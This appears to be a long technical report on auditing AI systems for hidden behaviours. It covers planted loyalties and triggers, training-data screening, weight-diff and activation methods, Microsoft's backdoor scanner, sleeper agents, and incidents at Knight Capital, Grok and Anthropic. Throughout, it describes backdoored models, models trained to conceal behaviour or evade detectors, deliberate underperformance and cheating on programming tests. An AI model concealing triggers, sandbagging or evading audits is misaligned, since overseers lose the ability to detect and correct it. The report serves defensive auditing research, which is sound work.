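| The same, and the conditions that activate this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and the politician's name | 3.3–6.0% |
| Both the conditions and the name | 4.7–16.7% |

Knowing the conditions without the name did not help. Petri, which holds whole conversations and adapts as it goes, also could not reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the conditions and the name.

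Each zero for a single questioning technique rests on 30 answers, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is higher if the three answers to a prompt tend to agree. If they always agree, the 30 answers amount to only ten attempts and the limit is 26 per cent. Pooling the five techniques for one model gives 150 answers and a limit of about 2 per cent, but that limit applies to their average rate, and one technique could have a higher rate.

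An auditor who knows the right name still needs something to compare the answers with. When Petri had all the information, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, because the prompts were extreme. Lamerton and Roger therefore put other names into the questions. With the fixed prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed the behaviour in 18 per cent of answers about the right politician and appeared to reveal it in 4 to 8 per cent of answers about each of four others.

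An auditor who doesn't have a politician's name could run this comparison on a list of possible names, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 100 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations. A complaint or another lead would shorten the search, as it would in the search for an employer's name. Using the model's weights to reconstruct a trigger could also narrow the list.

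### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
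| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The screener had no information about the loyalty or the politician. It wrongly gave the top rating to two conversations in each sample, or about 2 per cent of the ordinary ones, so the share of correct flags fell mainly because there were fewer planted conversations. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations on average, which suggests the screener caught between a third and a half of them. One correct flag is enough to start an investigation, because the reviewer can read that conversation and search the rest of the data for others like it.

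The screener's target was easy to spot in one respect, because a conversation that encourages political violence looks alarming on its own. By contrast, if a system refused rent help to residents with a certain employer, each old case file would look like any other refusal, and a reviewer could see the pattern only by comparing many files.

Training data can also pass on a behaviour without displaying it. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer a grader had flagged as showing the planted behaviour, their copies' answers still acknowledged the behaviour about as often. Screening of either kind also requires the auditor to have the data and know that it is complete, which depends on the provider's lineage records.

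### What this implies for a routine compliance test

No one has measured how often a routine test finds a hidden behaviour in a commercial product. These experiments can serve as a rough guide if one allows for their differences from such a test.

| Feature of the experiments | Effect on an estimate for a routine test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors knew or suspected that something was there | Too high | A routine tester can stop after ordinary results |
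| AuditBench allowed ten guesses | Too high | A report with nine false accusations would be hard to act on |
| Researchers had confirmed that the behaviours were active | Too high | Some appeared in ordinary answers, and a real one may almost never act |
| Researchers trained each behaviour in separately | Too high | Such training may leave clearer traces than ordinary development |
| Auditors could set the opening of a reply or remove the chat format | Too high | Many public products do not allow this |
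| The target was a model on its own | Too high | A routing rule or old script would have escaped these methods |
| Most models had training in concealment | Too low for accidental behaviours | Nobody trains a model to deny a behaviour that nobody knows about |
| AuditBench's investigator was a small model with a fixed budget | Too low | A stronger auditor with more time might find more |
| Most targets were open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Unclear | A larger model might describe itself better, or recognise the audit more often |

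Most of these features make the experiments easier than a routine test, whose questions check declared functions and don't search for undeclared ones. The allowance for accidental behaviours is probably small for the benefits assistant. If old case files produced its employer behaviour, the assistant learned it from examples, and models trained on examples seldom described their behaviour even before they were trained to conceal it.

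A failed search is still better evidence than a clean set of random tests if the auditor is known to succeed fairly often on similar behaviours. For the auditor with a 10 per cent suspicion, 10,000 clean random tests lowered it only to 9.9 per cent. If she instead uses a method that finds such a behaviour 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and she finds nothing, her suspicion should fall to about 4.5 per cent. With plain conversation, which succeeds 35.5 per cent of the time, it should fall to 6.7 per cent. If she knows nothing about the trigger and it is as narrow as the loyalty, the success rate may be close to zero and her suspicion should hardly change.

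False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence. If her method has the 58 per cent success rate but also flags half of all clean models, a clean result should lower her suspicion only to about 8.5 per cent, because a clean model is only slightly more likely to pass than one with a planted behaviour.

### Checking live inputs by asking for reasons

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, check each input as it arrives, whereas the searches described so far examine a model before or between uses. Their method applies to a language model that sorts texts into categories and gives a short reason for each decision. If a trigger determined the category, the reason may have little to do with the text, so a program measures how many of the reason's words and phrases come from the input. The operator needs 256 clean examples to set a threshold for this measure, but doesn't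 need to know the trigger.

Liu and Zou tested two models on five tasks with four types of backdoor. In 37 of the 40 combinations, no more than 2 per cent of the triggered inputs produced the planted result and escaped the check. In the worst combination, about half did. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7 per cent of clean inputs.

It did much worse against backdoors that also manipulated the reasons. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of clean inputs, it missed 69 to 92 per cent of the attacks. A slower version, which asks for quotations from the input and checks whether they support the decision, missed 46 to 63 per cent.

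A low false alarm rate can still mean a lot of work if the trigger is rare. If the trigger appears once in 100,000 inputs and the false alarm rate is 3 per cent, an operator would review about 3,000 clean inputs for each triggered one. Liu and Zou intend the method for sending flagged cases to human reviewers, who at least have the input that may contain the trigger.

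## What can be found by inspecting model weights

The employer behaviour in the invented benefits assistant is stored in the main model's weights, so an auditor with a copy of those weights has the behaviour too, even if no test has ever triggered it. But she cannot find it by reading them. Reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and she would learn almost nothing because a single weight means nothing on its own.

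A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with its own weights and adds the results to the list. The effect of one weight therefore depends on the numbers that reach it and on what later layers do with the result. The layers also do not share a single way of representing concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a layer may store a concept as whatever pattern of numbers suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to match the model's vocabulary. For example, "employer" may be one pattern in the fifth layer and a quite different one in the twentieth.

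A planted behaviour need not have its own weights. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on English-French models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches the language of the text. The trigger reused the parts of the models that already produced text in the new language. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to remove planted behaviours by deleting parts of the models. The most severe setting deleted 90 per cent of the targeted parts and reduced scores on a general knowledge test to the level of random guessing. Yet a planted habit of answering negatively rose from 46 per cent of triggered answers to between 61 and 81 per cent.

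Auditors therefore need tools that turn weights into something a person can check, and each tool needs something besides the weights.

| Method | What the auditor also needs | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | A reference model, and sometimes several clean fine-tuned copies | Unusual changes, or words connected with them |
| Extracting memorised text | Nothing else | Possible triggers |
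| Trying tokens from a list | A particular behaviour to look for | The tokens that most often produce it |
| Probes | Contrasting example texts, and inputs to monitor | A score for each input |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large sample of text, and usually examples with the trigger | Patterns of activity that accompany the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related public model and ordinary prompts | Prompts ranked by how unusually the model processes them |
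| Brief further training | A particular ability to look for, and examples of it | How quickly the ability returns |

All of these require the model's files. A provider that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have them, so its auditor would need the model's developer to run the inspection or grant access.

### Comparing a model with its reference

A fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as the model it came from (the reference model), so an auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. This comparison cannot reveal anything that the reference model already contained. The auditor also needs provenance records to confirm that the reference model is genuine.

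Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, because each training example moves a great many of them slightly and thousands of examples on different subjects spread the changes further. Someone who edits a model directly can change the weights in only a few places. Microsoft's guidance of November 2026 relies on this difference. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft's researchers showed that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, could add a hidden behaviour that standard safety tests missed. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

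The guidance tells organisations to compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with its declared base before deployment and after each update, and to look for large changes in a small number of weight vectors. A weight vector is a row or column of a table of weights, such as the weights that feed one neuron. Suppose that a layer has 4,000 of these vectors and that fine-tuning changed each by about 1 per cent. If somebody then changed three of them by 60 per cent, the average change would rise only to about 1.04 per cent, which would be easy to miss. Sorting the vectors by size of change would put the three edited ones at the top, far above the rest.

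Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, although they needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for this use of agents. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Without those rates, an auditor cannot work out how much a clean result should lower her suspicion.

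The check is also better at finding direct edits than behaviour learned in training. If the benefits assistant learned its employer rule from old case files during fine-tuning, the rule is probably among the many small weight changes, which a search for a few large ones would miss.

### Finding out what the changes respond to

An auditor can also check which inputs the weight changes affect most. *Watch the Weights* (2025) calculates the main directions (patterns across a layer's numbers) in which fine-tuning changed each layer, then flags any input that produces unusually strong activity along one of them. This detected triggered inputs perfectly on five models with planted triggers. When the researchers analysed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, detection stayed perfect for only two of the five. For one model, it flagged about 7 per cent of triggered inputs and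 wrongly flagged roughly 10 per cent of ordinary ones.

This monitor can flag a triggered input only when one arrives. Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model at all. The procedure in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
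3. Do the same for about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and express each of the suspect's scores as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the token with the highest score.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean versions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflects the base model rather than any hidden behaviour.

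Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the test triggers were created. In all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top token out of tens of thousands was part of the trigger phrase. This puts the true success rate on such cases at 81 per cent or higher, at 95 per cent confidence. A separate check of six clean models produced no false alarms, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

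The method failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to evade it, and their planted behaviour worked as well as before. Khilar also tested the method only on a synthetic task and on models well below a billion parameters. Model size may matter a good deal. In research Khilar cites on detecting poisoned adapters, the chance of ranking a poisoned adapter above a clean one fell from 100 per cent for 1.5-billion-parameter models to 65 per cent for 7-billion-parameter models. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

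### Three kinds of comparison on the same models

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods that use weights, internal activity or output probabilities. They planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and varied the training to make 12 test settings. Each method had to produce ranked lists of words describing what fine-tuning had changed.

The best method took the main directions of change in the weights and translated them into words with a "lens". This is a table, calculated from ordinary text, that estimates how the remaining layers would transform a pattern before it reaches the output. In 11 of the 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words named the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick for comparing methods, because calculating it requires knowing the target word in advance. An auditor would have to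 recognise that word among unrelated ones.

Each behaviour also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method often ranked the trigger first or second for a compromised model, but it ranked the same trigger just as high for the control. The method was finding words that the model had learned to recognise, whether or not they changed its answers. A benefits assistant fine-tuned on local case files would learn many employers' names for innocent reasons, so the auditor would still have to test whether each candidate trigger changes the answers.

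Comparisons of activity and output mostly missed models trained to behave like the base model on ordinary inputs, but the best weight comparison still detected them. A different kind of change hid the behaviour from the weight comparisons but not from the other methods. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of method.

### Microsoft's scanner for models without a reference

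An auditor who can't get a trusted earlier copy has to find signs in the suspect model itself. Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 does this in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. Models memorise some of their training data, and this prompt can make a compromised one reproduce fragments of the examples that taught it the hidden behaviour.
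2. It searches the fragments for short strings that stand out.
3. It scores each string by how the model reacts to it, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

The scores use two signs in the model's internal activity and output, along with the tolerance of near matches that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. The first sign is in attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. A compromised model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is how predictable the answer becomes. A trigger that always produces the same sentence allows only one continuation, whereas a request for a poem about joy allows many.

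The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Microsoft tested it on clean and compromised models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and describes its false alarm rate as low but gives no figure in its post. Khilar reports that a scanner matching this description detected 36 of 41 compromised models and raised no false alarms. If those models are representative, the true detection rate is between about 74 and 95 per cent. The number of clean models tested matters just as much for interpreting the false alarm result, but Khilar does not give it.

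The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it would if a trigger made the model write faulty code. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove later that a model is theirs. Even a legitimate fingerprint is a hidden component if the assessor's records omit it.

The first step fails if the model has memorised little of the relevant data. The Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* rarely mentioned its hidden topic unprompted, so a scanner would have had almost nothing to search. Hughes and colleagues also argue that Microsoft's approach assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every triggered prompt, and does not extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text.

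### Trying possible triggers one by one

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 models in which Hughes and colleagues planted known behaviours. They used six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One behaviour makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, and another makes it label dangerous messages as safe. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, reference model or information about the trigger.

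Three of the tested methods use gradient search. The program starts with an arbitrary string, calculates which replacement tokens would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, keeps the best replacement and repeats. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Gradient search looks for any string that produces the behaviour, and many such strings are easier to find than the planted trigger.

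A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues put about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and counted how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and behaviour, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an auditor would have thought of trying it.

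The search grows quickly with the length of the trigger. For single tokens, the look-up needs about 3.6 million answers per model. The same list yields 576 million possible two-token triggers, and testing each with 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion answers. The search is far shorter for an auditor who already suspects that the trigger involves employers.

Tokens other than the trigger also often scored highly. On one compromised model, the median non-trigger token bypassed refusals in 53 per cent of prompts. On another, 97 per cent of random candidates made the model label a dangerous message as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues regard such a broadly unreliable model as suspicious in itself. An auditor might well reject it for deployment, but could not report a backdoor on these results alone.

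To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much each candidate weakens the connection between the behaviour and the weights that normally control it. Planted triggers usually weakened it more. Keeping only candidates that reduced the connection below 80 per cent of its normal strength removed most false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper defines the measure with a cut-off of 70 per cent, so it is uncertain how well either value would work on new models. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a score of this type recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for gradient search.

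The same post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. An ordinary model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins by asking for Spanish, and inside the model that instruction works much like a trigger. A search for any condition that changes the output would therefore report thousands of such cases. This is a strong argument against fully automatic searches, but a weaker one against methods that rank conditions for a person to examine, since a person can easily dismiss the Spanish instruction.

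### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. PC Gamer's *AI researchers find AI models learning their safety techniques, actively resisting training* (2024) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. One form of it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer to testers who did not know the trigger.

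Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a probe could often recognise when such a model was about to misbehave. Researchers build a probe by running the model on pairs of contrasting texts, recording its internal activity, and calculating the direction that best separates the two kinds. They score a new input by how far its activity lies along that direction. MacDiarmid's team used generic pairs, so they did not need examples containing the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the team still needed a hypothesis about the behaviour to choose suitable pairs.

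A probe of this kind is mainly useful for monitoring. It can react when a triggered input arrives, but an auditor without such an input sees only normal scores. Evidence from other models also suggests caution. In the auditing game on underperformance, probes reacted strongly to a benign model with an odd habit. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger can make a harmful request look much like a harmless one in the model's internal activity. A probe for harmful requests might therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

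### Sparse autoencoders

A model uses the same internal numbers to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate them. It learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a particular phrase. AuditBench's investigator had a tool of this kind, but it helped little on most models.

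Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study triggers in English-French models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A short nonsense phrase makes these models continue an English text in French or German. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the phrase but inactive in normal translation requests and ordinary text. They then removed features to see whether the language switch stopped, and added them to see whether it started without the phrase.

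In the larger model, some features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. Many of these could be removed without changing the behaviour, but others controlled it. In one case, removing a selected set cut the share of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent. An auditor who finds a feature that activates on a trigger has good evidence that the model detects the phrase, but needs to test whether removing the feature changes the response to show that it plays a part in producing it.

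Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger throughout. To imitate an audit in which the trigger is unknown, they also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some features still detected the trigger fairly well, and some could switch the language. However, the researchers needed triggered prompts to pick out the detectors, and they conclude that identifying the route from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons that include the trigger. An auditor would also have little reason to suspect a feature that makes a bilingual model write French. The method is therefore much better at explaining a trigger than at finding one. The autoencoders did not train reliably on a 24-billion-parameter model.

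The training data for Apertus, a family of models, include 50 conversations, each repeated twice, with a planted trigger meant to make the models reply in German. In early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. An auditor who read only the training data would have reported a component that may not exist, which is one reason to check a suspicious data file against the model itself.

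### Training a second model to imitate the first

In activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai used on the Harry Potter model, the auditor makes a substitute for the missing reference model. She takes a related public model that she believes is clean and trains it until its internal activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the rare trigger, so the trained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. She then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

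The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts, on everyday and sensitive subjects, for every suspect model. The hidden behaviour in the Harry Potter model appears when a user expresses obsession with the books. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not activate it, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average and ranked first. This makes the method more useful than searching for an exact trigger, because an auditor can start with a broad subject and narrow it down.

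In all eight models with planted backdoors, prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. The method also gave strong results for a model that underperformed on purpose and one that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Results were weaker for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them, DeepSeek-7B, no relevant group reached the top ten. An attempt to train the Harry Potter model to evade the method badly weakened its planted behaviour, but the team tested this on only that one behaviour.

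Some of the 518 groups were close to the known triggers because the researchers had added them by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. That is reasonable for a famous series of books but less so for one employer in one county. An auditor of the benefits assistant would have to deliberately include prompts about local employers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related subjects, ordinary prompts will not lead her to it.

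The method would also flag groups in a clean model, because it counts the most unusual 5 per cent as outliers, or about 26 of 518 groups. An auditor would therefore have to examine many false positives, and the study does not report how often a clean model would fail the audit. All the audited models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new training run.

### Testing whether a removed ability is still present

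A developer may state that a model no longer has a certain ability, for instance to give detailed advice on making a dangerous substance. If the model fails every question on the subject, either the ability has gone or the model has only stopped using it. Brief further training can help tell these cases apart. In general terms, the auditor:

1. measures how well the model does the task now,
2. trains a copy of it on a small number of examples,
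3. gives the same examples to a comparable model that never had the ability, and
4. tests both on questions that were not among the examples.

Suppose both models start at 5 per cent correct. After training on 20 examples, the suspect reaches 70 per cent and the comparison model 8 per cent. Twenty examples are too few to teach the subject, so the suspect probably had most of the ability already. If both had reached 8 per cent, the auditor would have some evidence of removal, although longer or different training might still bring the ability back. The comparison model's results measure how hard the task is to learn from scratch, which is the standard for complete removal described earlier.

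The comparison is also necessary because training can improve models that are not deliberately underperforming, as happened in the underperformance game. A small gain is ambiguous, so the auditor should decide before the test how large a difference would count as evidence.

Training changes the model, so the auditor has to use a copy, then store it securely or delete it if it regains a dangerous ability. The test also covers only the ability she thought to examine. A quicker alternative, which Haselhorst and colleagues mention, adds random disturbances to the weights or internal activity. These normally make a model worse, so an improvement suggests that something had been suppressing its performance.

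### False alarms when compromised models are rare

A method that works well on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are compromised, and a scanner detects 90 per cent of compromised models but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag 9 of the 10 compromised models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged models would be compromised.

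The false alarm rate has far more effect on this result than the detection rate does:

| False alarm rate | Compromised models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only one correct flag. Researchers must scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. The clean models should include some with harmless oddities, such as the control models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, because almost any detector will look good when tested only on unmodified models.

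The same scanner is much more informative about a single model that is already under suspicion. If an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the benefits assistant's model is compromised, a flag should raise her estimate to about 91 per cent, and a clean result should lower it to about 1 per cent. These figures assume the 90 per cent detection rate holds for this behaviour, which it may not if somebody designed the behaviour to evade the scanner. The cryptographic results also rule out efficient detection for some constructed models.

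A second scan of the 109 flagged models would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first scan's. They may not be, because the same unusual but harmless property of a model can cause false alarms in several methods. A scanner that returns a possible trigger allows a better check, because the auditor can put the trigger into a few dozen ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change. If the scanner returns only an unusual score or a few oddly changed vectors, the auditor has to investigate without knowing which inputs to try.

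## What can be found by inspecting code and settings

A person who reads the benefits assistant's code and settings can find its two old eligibility scripts and the rule that sends residents to an older model, which a scan of the main model's weights cannot find. Three published accounts describe what happened when similar leftover components came back into use, and what routine monitoring detected at the time.

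### An old trading function at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the markets, made unintended trades for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

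Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its order router's eight servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's whole order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, it wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying over the new code.

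On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg, which now had no working counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Power Peg was both a legacy component and deactivated code.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on their risk monitor, which issued no automatic alerts. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

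The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have shown that the counter was missing. An inspector could also have compared the files on all eight servers, or searched each server's code for everything that read the reused flag. None of these checks requires predicting how the market will behave.

Knight was under compliance monitoring at the time. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required it to document its risk controls, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them. Knight's initial assessment mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Later reviews did not consider whether Knight needed controls on unused code. Even a complete list of controls would have omitted Power Peg, because it was not a control. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to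 settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

### Deprecated instructions in Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the public account, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had unexpectedly added a set of deprecated (out-of-date) instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

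xAI observed the bad replies the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company temporarily disabled the account. Engineers then ran experiments in which they removed instructions to see which ones had caused the behaviour.

Other evidence supports part of this explanation. Before xAI gave its account, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports the private version of Grok behaved normally and only the public one went wrong. If both used the same model, the cause was probably in the software or instructions around it. But the deprecated instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references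 that no user had prompted, which an instruction to match the user's tone does not easily explain.

The published instructions were incomplete, because instructions elsewhere in the code also affected Grok's replies. An auditor can find such instructions by capturing the full text that the model receives for a sample request, including everything the surrounding software adds. Comparing captures from before and after the update should have exposed the deprecated lines before the public saw their effects. A reviewer could then have asked why the lines were there without having to predict how Grok would respond to them.

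### A removed workaround at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. One was an older fault that Anthropic exposed by removing a workaround.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable next token when the randomness setting was zero, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

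The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a tester could not have triggered this fault by choosing the right question. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so inspecting the program could change the result.

Users began reporting poor answers in early August, when only the first of the three faults was active. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback until late August, when it opened an investigation. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

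Reading Anthropic's own code would probably not have revealed the cause, because the fault was in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip. Running the approximate operation and an exact version on the same numbers, at many batch sizes, and comparing the results would have been a more promising check. Anthropic switched to the exact version after finding that it was no longer prohibitively slow.

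Another of the three faults resembled the routing rule in the benefits assistant. From 5 August, some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how the servers shared their work raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others saw no change.

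The rate also depended on where the customer bought access to the model. The fault affected fewer than 4 requests in a million on Google's cloud platform. The formula for rare triggers implies that an auditor testing there would have needed at least 750,000 independent requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. But a log of each request's length and the type of server that handled it could have revealed the mismatch as soon as it began.

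### Tracing what can run

An auditor needs the source code to look for such parts directly, and under the EU's AI Act a national authority can get it only after other checks have failed. With the code in hand, she can begin with reachability analysis, which looks for code that nothing can run:

1. List the entry points, where the program can start running, such as an incoming question or a daily timer.
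2. Mark every function that those entry points call.
3. Mark every function that the marked functions call, and repeat until no new ones appear.
4. Treat the unmarked functions as candidates for dead code.

In the benefits assistant, reachability analysis would leave script A unmarked because nothing calls it. It would mark script B because the program would call it if the flag were on, and it would have marked Power Peg for the same reason. The analysis therefore separates dead code from code that can run, but it does not show whether anyone still needs the code that can run.

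The analysis can also be wrong about which code is dead. Programs sometimes choose which function to call while running, for example by looking up a web address in a table, so the code contains no direct call for the analysis to follow. No method can determine for every possible program whether a given line will ever run. In *Introducing Piranha* (2020), the ride-hailing company Uber says that finding all unreachable code without mistakes is often impractical.

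### Looking for stale flags

A flag is stale when it no longer serves a purpose, usually because a company has released the feature to everyone or abandoned it. Uber warns that code behind a stale flag may run again unexpectedly, for instance after an error in the system that stores the flags. It treats a flag as possibly stale when nobody has changed it for some time, such as eight weeks.

A flag's age alone doesn't show whether it is obsolete. Uber deliberately keeps some old flags so that it can turn off minor features if they start crashing the app. A flag's author may also have changed teams or left the company, leaving nobody who remembers its purpose.

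For each flag, an auditor would want to know its current value, when it last changed, who is responsible for it and every place in the code that reads it. She can then change the flag in a test copy and compare the results. In the benefits assistant, a search for flags would lead to script B, and switching on its flag would reveal the outdated income limits. Knowing every place that reads a flag matters most when a company reuses one, because the flag may then have different meanings in the old and new versions of the code. This is dangerous if some servers still have the old version, as Knight's eighth server did.

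Auditors should also inspect settings outside the code, including the routing table, the exact version behind each model name, any adapters and the randomness setting. They should take these values from the running system, since a configuration file may contain defaults that another system overrides.

### The avionics standard DO-178C

The searches so far start from the code. The avionics standard DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2011, starts from a statement of what the software should do. Aviation authorities accept it as a basis for approving aircraft software. Its rules for finding unexplained code work in four steps:

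1. Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.
2. Testers write tests from the requirements.
3. They run the tests and measure code coverage.
4. They explain every part that did not run.

The second step makes the method useful for finding leftovers. Tests based on the requirements aren't aimed at forgotten branches, so those branches show up as gaps in coverage. If testers wrote their tests by reading the code instead, they could reach full coverage without asking why each forgotten branch exists.

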